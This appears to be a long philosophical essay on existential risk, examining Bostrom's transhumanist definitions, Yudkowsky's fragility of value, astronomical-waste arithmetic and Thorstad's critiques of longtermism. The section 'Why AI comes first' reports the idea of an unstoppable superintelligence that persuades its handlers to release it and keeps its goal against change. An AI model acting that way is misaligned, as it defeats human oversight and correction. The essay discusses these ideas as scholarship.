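| Permanent failure to reach maturity | Crunch | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild, because it has used up the easily mined coal and oil |
| Maturity in an irredeemably flawed form | Shriek | One uploaded mind makes itself vastly more intelligent and stops everyone else from following |
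| Ruin after maturity | Whimper | A race to colonise space favours those who spend all their resources on further colonising |

The transhumanism is clearest in the 2002 version. A crunch is a future in which humans live on but can never develop into posthumans. A shriek is one in which they become posthuman, but only within "an extremely narrow band" of what is possible and desirable. The 2013 classes refer instead to technological maturity, which a civilisation of unmodified humans might in principle reach. But Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom as saying that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

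The class of catastrophes can be very wide, depending on what counts as "desirable". Bostrom pointed out that many people now alive want the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include most of them, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, unless life extension or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) allowed them to take part. He recognized that whether it has to include them is a deep problem about value, and he left it unresolved.

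He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. That figure covers all four classes of disaster, not just extinction. But he said that crunches seemed much less likely than bangs and should not dominate anyone's thinking for the time being.

### A billion good years

Cremer and Kemp's example of a billion fair and sustainable years without major technological progress is a useful test of these definitions because nothing else is wrong with such a society. Suppose everyone has enough to eat, governments are fair, and medicine and computing stay about where they are now. Each generation dies of old age and leaves the planet in good order for the next.

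Under the 2002 classification, this is a crunch if the society can never become posthuman. Most of Bostrom's examples are less pleasant. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power, and he mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. But he also listed "technological arrest", in which nobody oppresses anyone and the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult, so a just society can suffer a crunch too.

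Technological arrest is an odd example, though, because if humanity could never have overcome the difficulties, it is hard to see what potential it lost.

The word "permanently" also needs care. If every generation of the peaceful society could restart research but chooses not to, its potential seems to remain intact until the last generation dies. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by loss of potential or of expected value. Under the expected-value definition, most of the loss occurs as soon as a restart becomes very unlikely, even if nothing prevents one.

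However, Bostrom explained that a "terminal" risk either wipes out its victims or does them such lasting damage that they have far less chance "to live the sort of life they aspire to". People who aspire to a just and peaceful life, and get it for a billion years, have not suffered damage of this sort. Bostrom can call this a catastrophe for them only by appealing to what they could have become, whether or not they want it.

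Cremer and Kemp's objection to equating such a society with nuclear extinction rests on more than the classification. If the peaceful society realises a thousandth of the value of a posthuman future, it loses 99.9 per cent of the possible value and extinction loses 100 per cent, so the two are almost the same when measured against the best possible future. Measured from zero, they differ by a billion years of good lives. Transhumanism encourages the first measurement because it sets the best possible future so high. Without it, the peaceful society might come fairly close to the best that humans can do on one planet, though a total utilitarian could still regret all the people who never lived on other planets.

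They also object to who gets to decide what humanity's potential is. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of respondents were male and the median age was between 30 and 33. They concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but argue that a field that claims to speak for all of humanity should not rely on one such view alone. This is reasonable even if Bostrom is right about posthumans.

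Toby Ord's more recent definition is broader. As quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and adds that he doesn't mean "humanity" to exclude the value of animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. The definition doesn't mention posthumans or technological maturity. It is also harder to satisfy than Bostrom's, because an event can drastically curtail humanity's potential without destroying it.

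In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the example of a collapse caused by a catastrophe that also ruins the environment. He describes a dystopia as a civilisation that survives but gets stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value". The peaceful society is not extinct, collapsed or terrible, so it has not suffered a catastrophe under this classification.

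Ord's definition may not by itself escape the objection. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Ord thinks our descendants may settle entire galaxies and explore "modes of thought beyond our present understanding". This is close to what Bostrom said about the chimpanzee. If humanity's potential includes all that, a society that never leaves the Earth or changes human nature loses nearly all of it. Readers without transhumanist hopes can take "potential" to mean something more modest and still use Ord's definition. For those who share his hopes, the objection remains unless they judge a future by whether it is terrible rather than by how much better it could have been.

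Some critics would prefer to drop the idea of lost potential. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls Bostrom's definition "idiosyncratic" and points out that people more often use the term to mean human extinction. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species* goes further and claims that we should care about existential risk only in this everyday sense, because the technical sense depends on a utopia of digital posthumans that most people don't want.

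This leaves out too much. A tyranny with perfect surveillance could enslave all future generations without anyone dying early, but few people would regard it as an ordinary disaster from which humanity might recover. Counting it as a catastrophe requires some idea of lost value, though nothing as demanding as posthuman bliss. Someone with no interest in transhumanism can accept Ord's list of extinction, collapse and dystopia. But seeing the peaceful billion years as a catastrophe requires a transhumanist premise, or a desire for far more people than the Earth can hold.

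### Why AI comes first

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence would be better than humans at research, so it would probably develop any technology we can now foresee, and quickly. His list included an end to ageing and disease, fine control over mood and motivation, the uploading of minds, and the revival of cryonics patients. Without superintelligence, someone who wants to become posthuman would have to wait for each of these separately. Transhumanists could still have concentrated on genes or drugs, as Pearce did, and accepted that progress might take centuries. Bostrom also thought that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years.

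The same abilities could put posthuman life permanently out of reach. The first superintelligence might have no rival, and people might be unable to stop it from pursuing its main goal. Keeping it on an isolated computer might not help, because it could persuade its handlers to let it out. Bostrom therefore thought the choice of its main goal was extremely important. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would turn the Earth, and then space, into paperclip factories.

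Bostrom did not expect a superintelligence to correct a bad goal by itself. If your top goal is X, and you believe that changing yourself to want Y would make X less likely, you have no reason to change. He used this argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal, an idea he took from Yudkowsky, would stay friendly, but it applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It applies less well to people, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal, so he recommended giving AI an explicit one.

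A few volunteers could try gene therapy first and report back. No such trial is possible with a superintelligence that nobody can stop or correct, so the fastest route to posthuman values may not allow the "careful, incremental exploration" that made Bostrom's argument about those values persuasive.

He nevertheless concluded that we should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He assumed that somebody would eventually build it, and that once it existed it could protect us from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. Let *a* be the probability that superintelligence destroys us, and *n* the probability that nanotechnology does if it comes first. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, we survive with probability 1 − *a*. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both, and the probability of that is (1 − *n*)(1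 − *a*). If *a* is 20 per cent and *n* is 10 per cent, our chance of survival is 80 per cent in the first case and 72 per cent in the second.

The calculation holds *a* fixed, however. If researchers could use the extra years to reduce it from 20 to 5 per cent, our chances with nanotechnology first would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, and waiting would be safer. Acting "with great care" can therefore conflict with acting "as soon as possible", and Bostrom's argument does not establish how much speed to give up for care.

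### The fragility of value

A superintelligence that killed everyone would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. A transhumanist who welcomes posthuman successors needs a reason other than loyalty to our species not to count it among them. Bostrom suggested such a reason when he warned of a "false utopia", which looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

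Yudkowsky developed this idea in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morals shapes it. He had no objection to a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures he could not begin to understand, and said that this is what the future looks like if things go right. But he thought such a future would come about only if something that values it is in charge, and that most possible minds do not value it.

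Yudkowsky gave several examples of minds that share almost all our values but lack one. A mind without our dislike of repetition might find a single superb experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries with no consciousness to enjoy them, though he was not sure this was possible.

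Yudkowsky's argument depends on his claim that some features of human value behave more like factors in a multiplication than terms in a sum. He did not say that all of them do. Suppose a future has ten valuable features, each scored between 0 and 1. If it is perfect in nine respects and lacks the tenth, it scores 9 out of 10 when we add the scores and zero when we multiply them.

Consciousness is the most convincing example. If nobody is there to experience anything, many people would agree that very little of value remains, whatever else the machines achieve. Boredom is a more doubtful example because the repeating mind is, by hypothesis, not bored, and enjoys its experience as much the billionth time as the first. A classical utilitarian, who counts only happiness, would have to rate its future very highly, and might prefer it to a varied future with slightly less pleasure. The two ideas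 in the joint argument therefore conflict here, since someone who finds the endless replay worthless has given up the view that happiness is all that matters.

Critics can also question whether such minds would be so dull. Exploring is useful for nearly any goal, so a capable mind might keep seeking new information even if it didn't value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky replied that most such minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then exploit the best option they had found. Even if he underestimated how much they would explore, they would be doing it to make paperclips or get whatever else they wanted, and it's unclear why that would make the result good.

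A more serious limitation is that his conclusion holds only if one goal system, or several with the same defect, determines nearly everything. That would happen if the first superintelligence had no rivals, which Bostrom thought quite possible. If many people and machines with different values shared control, one mind's indifference to novelty would do much less damage.

### What people would want if they knew more

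If human values have many parts and losing one could be disastrous, programmers cannot safely rely on a short list of them. *Complexity of value*, an explanation of the problem on the site GreaterWrong, says there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A "meta" solution gives the AI a way to work out what to aim for instead of the aim itself.

Bostrom had already suggested something similar in his paper on AI ethics. If we don't know how to evaluate an outcome, he wrote, we could ask the superintelligence to estimate how we would have evaluated it after very long and careful thought, with more memory and better intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, made a similar estimate the basis of the AI's goal.

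A patient with a cold may demand antibiotics because she wants to get better, but she would drop the demand if she knew that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Her *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is closer to what she would want if she knew this than to what she asks for. The AI would *extrapolate* everyone's wishes by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then look for *coherence*, meaning agreement among the results. It would help end childhood cancer if nearly everybody would want that, but would hold back on uploading if people's extrapolated wishes about it differed widely.

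This resembles Lewis's test, applied to humanity instead of one person, and it has the same difficulty about whose judgement counts. A version of me who knew vastly more might want things that I find repellent, and somebody has to decide whether she has corrected my values or lost them. Yudkowsky gives part of an answer in *Value is Fragile*, where he argues that any standard for improving human morals has to come from our own brains. But people have more than one standard, and an AI that extrapolates by the wrong one could lose the kind of component of human value he was worried about. Nobody knows how far the considered wishes of billions of people would agree.

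Suppose that people, fully informed and thinking clearly, would still choose the society that lives peacefully for a billion years over a posthuman one. An AI following their extrapolated volition would leave them in it. This would be a crunch by the 2002 definition, but on Lewis's theory they would have lost nothing that was a value for them. A transhumanist who relies on Lewis therefore has to treat the appeal of posthuman life as a prediction about what people would want, which could turn out to be false.

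### Is it un-transhumanist to worry?

In an essay published by IEET, the social philosopher Steve Fuller called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Fuller prefers a "proactionary" attitude, focused on what people could gain from radical change, to a precautionary one focused on preventing the worst.

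Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who calmly worked out what might follow a nuclear war. Kahn suggested, for instance, that a rise in genetic mutations could make people more tolerant of biological diversity. Fuller believes this thinking helped promote racially mixed marriages and disability-friendly environments in the 1960s, even though the war never happened. He recommends imagining that some catastrophes have already happened and redesigning the world so that we can carry on.

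This is sensible advice for disasters that leave survivors, and Fuller considers the loss of a substantial part of humanity much more likely than the loss of everyone. But Bostrom would class most such disasters as endurable. Extinction would leave no one to carry on or learn from it. Fuller also argues for the Cold War approach by pointing out that none of the worst scenarios came true. Bostrom had warned against this kind of inference, because people can only look back on disasters that their species survived, however likely extinction was.

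Transhumanism is also compatible with caution. Bostrom wrote that it "does not entail technological optimism", and he made security a condition of everything else transhumanists want. Someone who hopes to live for centuries has more to lose from a fatal accident than someone who expects to die at eighty. Fuller could reply that too much caution would also prevent the change transhumanists hope for, but this complaint fits Bostrom poorly, since he also wrote "as soon as possible".

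Fuller adds that Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and intelligent machines, and refuses to consider that being human might not require the body of *Homo sapiens*. This is wrong about Bostrom's earlier work. He discussed uploading at length, and he defined existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever body it has.

Fuller is more persuasive about what he calls our primary existential risk, "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want whatever world they think is most likely. The generation after a great technological change may approve of it mainly because they grew up with it. This is a problem for Bostrom's hope that posthumans would confirm the value of posthuman life, since they might have approved of almost any life they ended up with. It is at least as much of a problem for the proactionary attitude, because the survivors'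 approval would be poor evidence that the risk had been worth taking. Fuller admits that those who died in the transition, or formed their values before it, might not share that approval.

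## What utilitarianism contributes to the argument

A transhumanist could regard the loss of a posthuman future as one great misfortune among many, but total utilitarians rank it above nearly all others because they also count how many people would have lived in that future.

### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though most people believe the opposite.

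If ten billion people are alive when the war starts, killing 99 per cent of them means 9.9 billion deaths, and killing everyone means another 100 million. Anyone who counts only the dead will therefore agree with most people that the first 9.9 billion deaths are the greater loss. On the total view, people who would have been born later also count. Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years, or ten million centuries. If the survivors would rebuild, and ten billion people would live in each century, extinction prevents 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Killing the last 100 million people is then roughly ten million times worse than killing the other 9.9 billion.

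Other estimates vary widely. Rendall mentions one that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99 per cent. He also mentions Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of human extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion. That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, so it includes very little for the loss of future generations.

The comparison also depends on the survivors recovering. If they had only an even chance of rebuilding, and would otherwise die out, the war that killed 99 per cent would already have removed half of humanity's expected future, and killing the survivors would remove the other half. Parfit's gap between the two wars is widest when the smaller one leaves humanity's long-term prospects largely intact.

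People disagree about whether the absence of later generations is a loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sorts the possible views into three groups. Antinatalists think a world with later generations is worse than one without them, and pronatalists think it is better. People who accept "restricted neutrality" think it is neither better nor worse, subject to a condition about which other outcomes are available. Total utilitarians agree with the pronatalists whenever the later lives would be good on balance.

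Parfit thought that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would say, as Henry Sidgwick did, that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would so vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world) and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit's example was ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

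So a person can agree with Parfit about extinction without being a utilitarian. But the two groups would disagree about how much the size of the future matters. A total utilitarian would say that adding a second galaxy full of competent composers doubles the total value, while someone who cares most about the highest achievements would say it adds little.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how large total welfare could become. He pointed out that the energy of stars was already going unused, and that an advanced civilisation could have used it to support people living worthwhile lives.

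Nick Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. By one estimate, a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, so all the stars together would support 10<sup>55</sup>. If running a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, that is enough for 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives.

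A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10<sup>29</sup>. He assumed that simulated people would have experiences like ours and that simulating their surroundings would take little extra computing power.

For readers who doubt that computers can be conscious, he gave a second estimate that assumed ordinary human bodies. If each star could sustain ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup>. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) lives.

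Bostrom called both figures conservative. Another author had estimated 10<sup>46</sup> lives a century by assuming that people could use all of the supercluster's lost energy, which Bostrom rejected because no known technology comes remotely close to doing that. He also ignored everything beyond the supercluster, partly because more distant regions are more likely to have been reached by someone else first. But the figures are conservative only about the engineering, assuming that humanity settles the supercluster at all, and are not estimates of how many people will probably live.

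### From speed to safety

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should draw a lesson other than haste from these numbers, even though they seem to support it. Even on the lower estimate, research that brought settlement forward by one second would add ten trillion lives, and he remarked that few other philanthropic causes could match that.

Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to settle the supercluster, *T* the number of years the settled region can support life, and *u* the value it would produce each year. If settlement starts *d* years late, the expected value of the future is *p* × *u* × (*T* − *d*).

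Suppose we can raise *p* by one percentage point by going more slowly. The delay is worth accepting as long as

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × *T*,

which means that *d* must be less than 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). Since a probability can't exceed 1, the acceptable delay is always at least a hundredth of *T*. If *T* is a billion years, that is ten million years. If *p* starts at 49 per cent, it is twenty million. Bostrom's figure was "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions.

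Nobody could realistically delay technology by ten million years. Any delay people might actually cause would last years or decades, so even a tiny improvement in the odds of survival would make up for it. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The value per year, *u*, appears on both sides of the comparison between speed and safety, so it cancels out. Safety wins because the future is very long compared with the delay, whether the supercluster holds 10<sup>38</sup> digital minds or 10<sup>23</sup> human beings, and even if nobody leaves the Earth. The huge populations matter only when we compare existential risk with something else, such as malaria.

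*Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, presents the same reasoning in relative terms. The universe has lasted about ten billion years, so it probably loses no more than about one part in ten billion of its usable resources each year. A decade's delay would therefore waste about a billionth of what we could achieve. With a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade, we would lose a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much.

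Bostrom summarized his conclusion in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which is a little too simple. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, making the future 2 per cent better does as much good as raising that chance to 51 per cent. A future 2 per cent worse than it could have been is hardly an existential catastrophe, so someone who followed the maxim literally would ignore the first improvement, though a utilitarian should value both equally.

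He also limited the conclusion to people who count everyone's welfare, including that of people who might exist in the future. On a person-affecting view, he thought, one would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive now would benefit only if they lived long enough.

### How much utilitarianism does this need?

Bostrom claimed that many other views would support the same verdict. Someone could value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as their way of evaluating outcomes met two conditions. It had to be *aggregative*, meaning that one person's welfare counts for no less because many other people are also happy, and it could not give welfare less weight for coming later. He thought both conditions could be relaxed. Only some significant part of the good had to be aggregative, and "some degree" of discounting for time would not change the verdict.

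He was right about aggregation, at least for the choice between speed and safety. Suppose the people alive in any one century can never contribute more value than twenty billion happy lives would. The whole supercluster is then worth no more in any century than two well-populated Earths. But value still adds up across the ten million centuries in a billion years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is still worth a delay of ten million years. Parfit had considered a limit of this kind and rejected it, because a view that limits the value of happy lives but not the badness of suffering has absurd implications. Anyone who accepts the limit anyway can keep Bostrom's conclusion about safety without relying on astronomical populations.

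The claim about discounting is less secure. If the value of a life falls by 0.1 per cent for each year we have to wait for it, the entire future counts for only about as much as 1,000 years at today's weight. A percentage point of survival would then be worth a delay of roughly ten years rather than ten million. At the same rate, a life 100,000 years from now, about the time light takes to cross our galaxy, counts for less than 10<sup>−43</sup> of a life today. Even 10<sup>38</sup> such lives would add up to less than one life today. Bostrom's "some degree" must therefore mean an extremely low rate, or one that falls towards zero over time.

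Most utilitarians reject discounting for time alone, since it is hard to see why a toothache should matter less because it happens later. This is utilitarianism's main contribution to the argument. A transhumanist who cares mainly about the next few centuries has no reason to prefer a ten-million-year delay to a one per cent risk, but someone who counts all good lives equally, whenever they occur, can hardly avoid that preference. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) states that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the future. Nick Beckstead, for instance, argued that humanity may survive for "millions, billions, or trillions of years", and that if so, the future's expected value is astronomically great.

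### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad questions that inference but not the ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts expected value and grants his opponents the total view. He then examines two claims that people often hold together: that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value, and that the risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent. He calls the second claim existential risk pessimism. Toby Ord's estimate is one in six, and the median guess at an Oxford conference in 2008 was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. Thorstad argues that high risk makes reducing it less valuable, or at best makes no difference, contrary to the natural assumption that reducing risk matters more when the risk is higher.

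His starting point is a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk, *r*, of extinction. We enjoy this century's value only if we survive it, the next century's only if we survive both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

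At a risk of 20 per cent, this comes to 4*v*, so the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 centuries.

If we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later centuries, our chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If we survive, we gain this century and the expected centuries after it, which are together worth *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*.

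With a 20 per cent risk, removing the danger for a century raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*. With a 2 per cent risk, it raises the value from 49*v* to 50*v*. The gain in both cases is *v*, the value of one century. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but the future we can expect is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Measuring the reduction in percentage points doesn't help the pessimist. Cutting the risk from 20 to 19 per cent adds only 0.05*v*, the value of five years, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent adds 0.5*v*.

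Bostrom thought that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. His figure differs so much from Thorstad's because he meant the chance that humanity *ever* settles the supercluster, which depends on every century until then, while Thorstad meant only the risk in this century. Confusing the two is one of the errors Thorstad later criticised in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, as a *Summary* of that paper explains. For humanity to have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century has to be below about one in two million. Making a single generation slightly safer does not come close to achieving this.

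*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, shows a parallel result about incentives. Extinction risk makes people who care about their descendants more impatient, because investments in the distant future are less likely to pay off, so the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the risk grows. The paper still recommends binding treaties and international coordination on AI safety, to make societies act with more foresight than they otherwise would.

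Even a benefit limited to one century can be large. If ten billion people live in a century, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a thousandth of itself, to 19.98 per cent, does as much good in Thorstad's model as creating ten million good lives. Very few charities do that much good. But cutting the risk by a trillionth of itself is worth only a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good. So whether work on existential risk is worthwhile depends on how much it achieves, as with any other cause.

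### Growth, and a sudden jump

Thorstad also considers the objection that future centuries could be much better or more populous than ours. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. With quadratic growth it is worth 100 times as much, and with cubic growth 1,000 times. We would expect roughly cubic growth if people spread through space at a steady speed in every direction. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

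| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* | 60.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* | 73,505*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* | 75 million *v* |
| 0.02% | 0.1*v* | 500*v* | 5 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Astronomical values appear only near the bottom of the table, where risk is low. Growth makes pessimism more damaging, because anyone is unlikely to reach the best centuries if risk is high.

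Efforts that reduce the risk in every century do not help the pessimist much either. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes human bodies, is very unlikely to be reached under these assumptions. Crossing our own galaxy takes about 1,000 centuries even at the speed of light, and with a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10<sup>−97</sup>.

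But on his figures, a single star could run 10<sup>25</sup> digital minds, so nobody would have to leave the solar system. Suppose people or machines do this ten centuries from now, and each century from then on is worth 10<sup>15</sup> times as much as this one. Even if the risk stays at 20 per cent a century forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching that point by about a quarter of a percentage point. Humanity could then expect about five such centuries, so the cut is worth more than ten trillion *v*.

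Thorstad's models of steady growth do not cover a jump like this. He could reasonably reply that a computer built around the sun and filled with happy minds is a very speculative basis for one's priorities. But his argument would then rely on doubts about the technology as well as on high risk.

### The time of perils

Pessimists usually respond to Thorstad differently, by arguing that the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many planets go through a "time of perils", after their inhabitants invent technologies that can destroy them and before they learn to control those technologies. Those who survive it may be safe for a very long time.

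To model this, Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level for good. Let *S* be the value of the future for a civilisation that has just reached safety. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*S*.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period and never exceeds *v*. The rest is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth.

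If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, *S* is 999*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16*v*. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 per cent, the same cut is worth about 160*v*. (In one passage, Thorstad gives 160 for the 0.1 per cent case, but his formula and table give 16.) The value falls quickly if the danger lasts longer. With a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the cut is worth 2.8*v* if the danger lasts ten centuries and 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty.

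Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do nearly anything to survive until then. The other faces the same daily risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the days she has.

Work on existential risk therefore has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts most of the reasons people give for expecting this.

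Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how, and that familiar improvements are too small. For instance, India and China each have over 15 per cent of the world's people. If either went from caring only about its own citizens to caring equally about everyone, it would care about less than seven times as many people. A country with 5 per cent would care about twenty times as many. The pessimist needs the risk to fall by a much larger factor than that.

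Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, existential risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of the safety sector, and under some conditions a society that allocates its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objects that the risks pessimists fear most, engineered pandemics and AI, come from advancing technology and not mainly from consumption, and that societies often allocate resources badly.

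Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, out of a total risk of one in six. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that takes over the Earth but can't deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements light years apart might be safer from each other, but they are many millennia in the future.

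In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that a superintelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing every other risk. He says it would take too long to discuss. This argument matters most to the case about AI because it is the only one that plausibly explains how risk could drop steeply within a century or two. In EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives a longer list of reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, including cheap detection of dangerous germs, space colonisation, AI aligned with human aims, and AI that maintains stable policies.

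The sum therefore depends on the technological forecast in two ways. Advanced technology is supposed to make the future enormous, through settled galaxies or digital minds, and safe enough to last. Each century would be worth much less without the predicted size, and most centuries would drop out of the sum without the predicted safety. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible should lower their estimates of both.

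We shouldn't always multiply the two probabilities together. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a superintelligence that would make the future both enormous and safe, the chance of such a future is 10 per cent, not the 1 per cent we would get by multiplying.

A constant risk per century is also a strange way to describe the danger from AI, because humanity will build its first superintelligence at most once. If that goes well, the same danger may not recur every century, although other inventions could bring their own.

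Defenders of the time of perils can add that Thorstad's "very low" risks are quite high by some standards. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of his argument, one reader observed that a risk of 0.01 per cent per century still makes it practically impossible to survive for ten billion years. The reader found this absurd, since engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of aircraft and computers by enormous factors. Nobody can test a civilisation to destruction before relying on it, as engineers can with aircraft. But the reply doesn't require certainty that the risk will fall that far. If it might fall to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000*v* if it did, and still about 160*v* if the chance of that were only 1 per cent.

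### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Acting on a 1 per cent chance may be reasonable, but the same arithmetic can justify acting on a far smaller one. A project with a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of securing Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> lives has an expected value of 10<sup>18</sup> lives, about a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Even if a critic showed that the project was a million times less likely to succeed than its backers thought, its expected value would still exceed that of saving everyone on Earth for certain. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let tiny probabilities of enormous value override ordinary goods.

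This means that doubts about AI risk may make no difference even when they should. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments that AI might take over show at most that power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal, not that the AI would want it badly enough to disempower humanity. He points out that money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He concludes that such doubts weaken the case for longtermism, because longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk. But anyone who multiplies by 10<sup>38</sup> could accept his criticism, divide their estimate of the risk by a thousand, and carry on as before.

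The best reply is that the case for attending to existential risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since estimates such as Ord's one in six are much larger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead as saying it would be "overconfident" to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

Even so, any one person's work presumably has a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe, but the same is true of many worthwhile activities. If ten thousand researchers together cut the risk by one percentage point, each reduces it by one in a million on average. Someone who ignored every probability that small would never wear a seat belt on a short drive, although the risk over a lifetime of short drives is considerable.

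Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism also faces a more general difficulty. Suppose one project is certain to save a million lives, a second would save ten times as many but is 1 per cent less likely to work, and each later project changes the payoff and the probability by the same factors. Each project looks like an improvement on the one before. After 2,000 steps, the chance of success is about two in a billion, and the payoff is a number with more than 2,000 digits. Anyone who refuses the last project has to say that, at some step, a tenfold gain did not make up for a 1 per cent lower chance of getting it. That is awkward to say, though perhaps not worse than giving up the certainty of saving a million lives for a chance of two in a billion.

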